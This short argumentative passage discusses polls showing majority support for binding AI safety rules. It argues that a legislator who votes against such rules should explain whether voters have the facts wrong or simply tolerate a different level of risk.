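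The critics are right that no poll on AI obliges legislators to follow it, but legislators can still owe the public an explanation. If polls from rival sponsors keep finding majorities for binding safety rules, including when respondents hear about the rules' possible drawbacks, a senator who votes against the rules may still be right. But the senator should be able to say whether voters have misjudged the facts or the disagreement is about how much risk to take. Evidence could change voters' minds about the facts, but a senator who disagrees with them about how much risk to take is overruling them on a question where they know as much as anyone.
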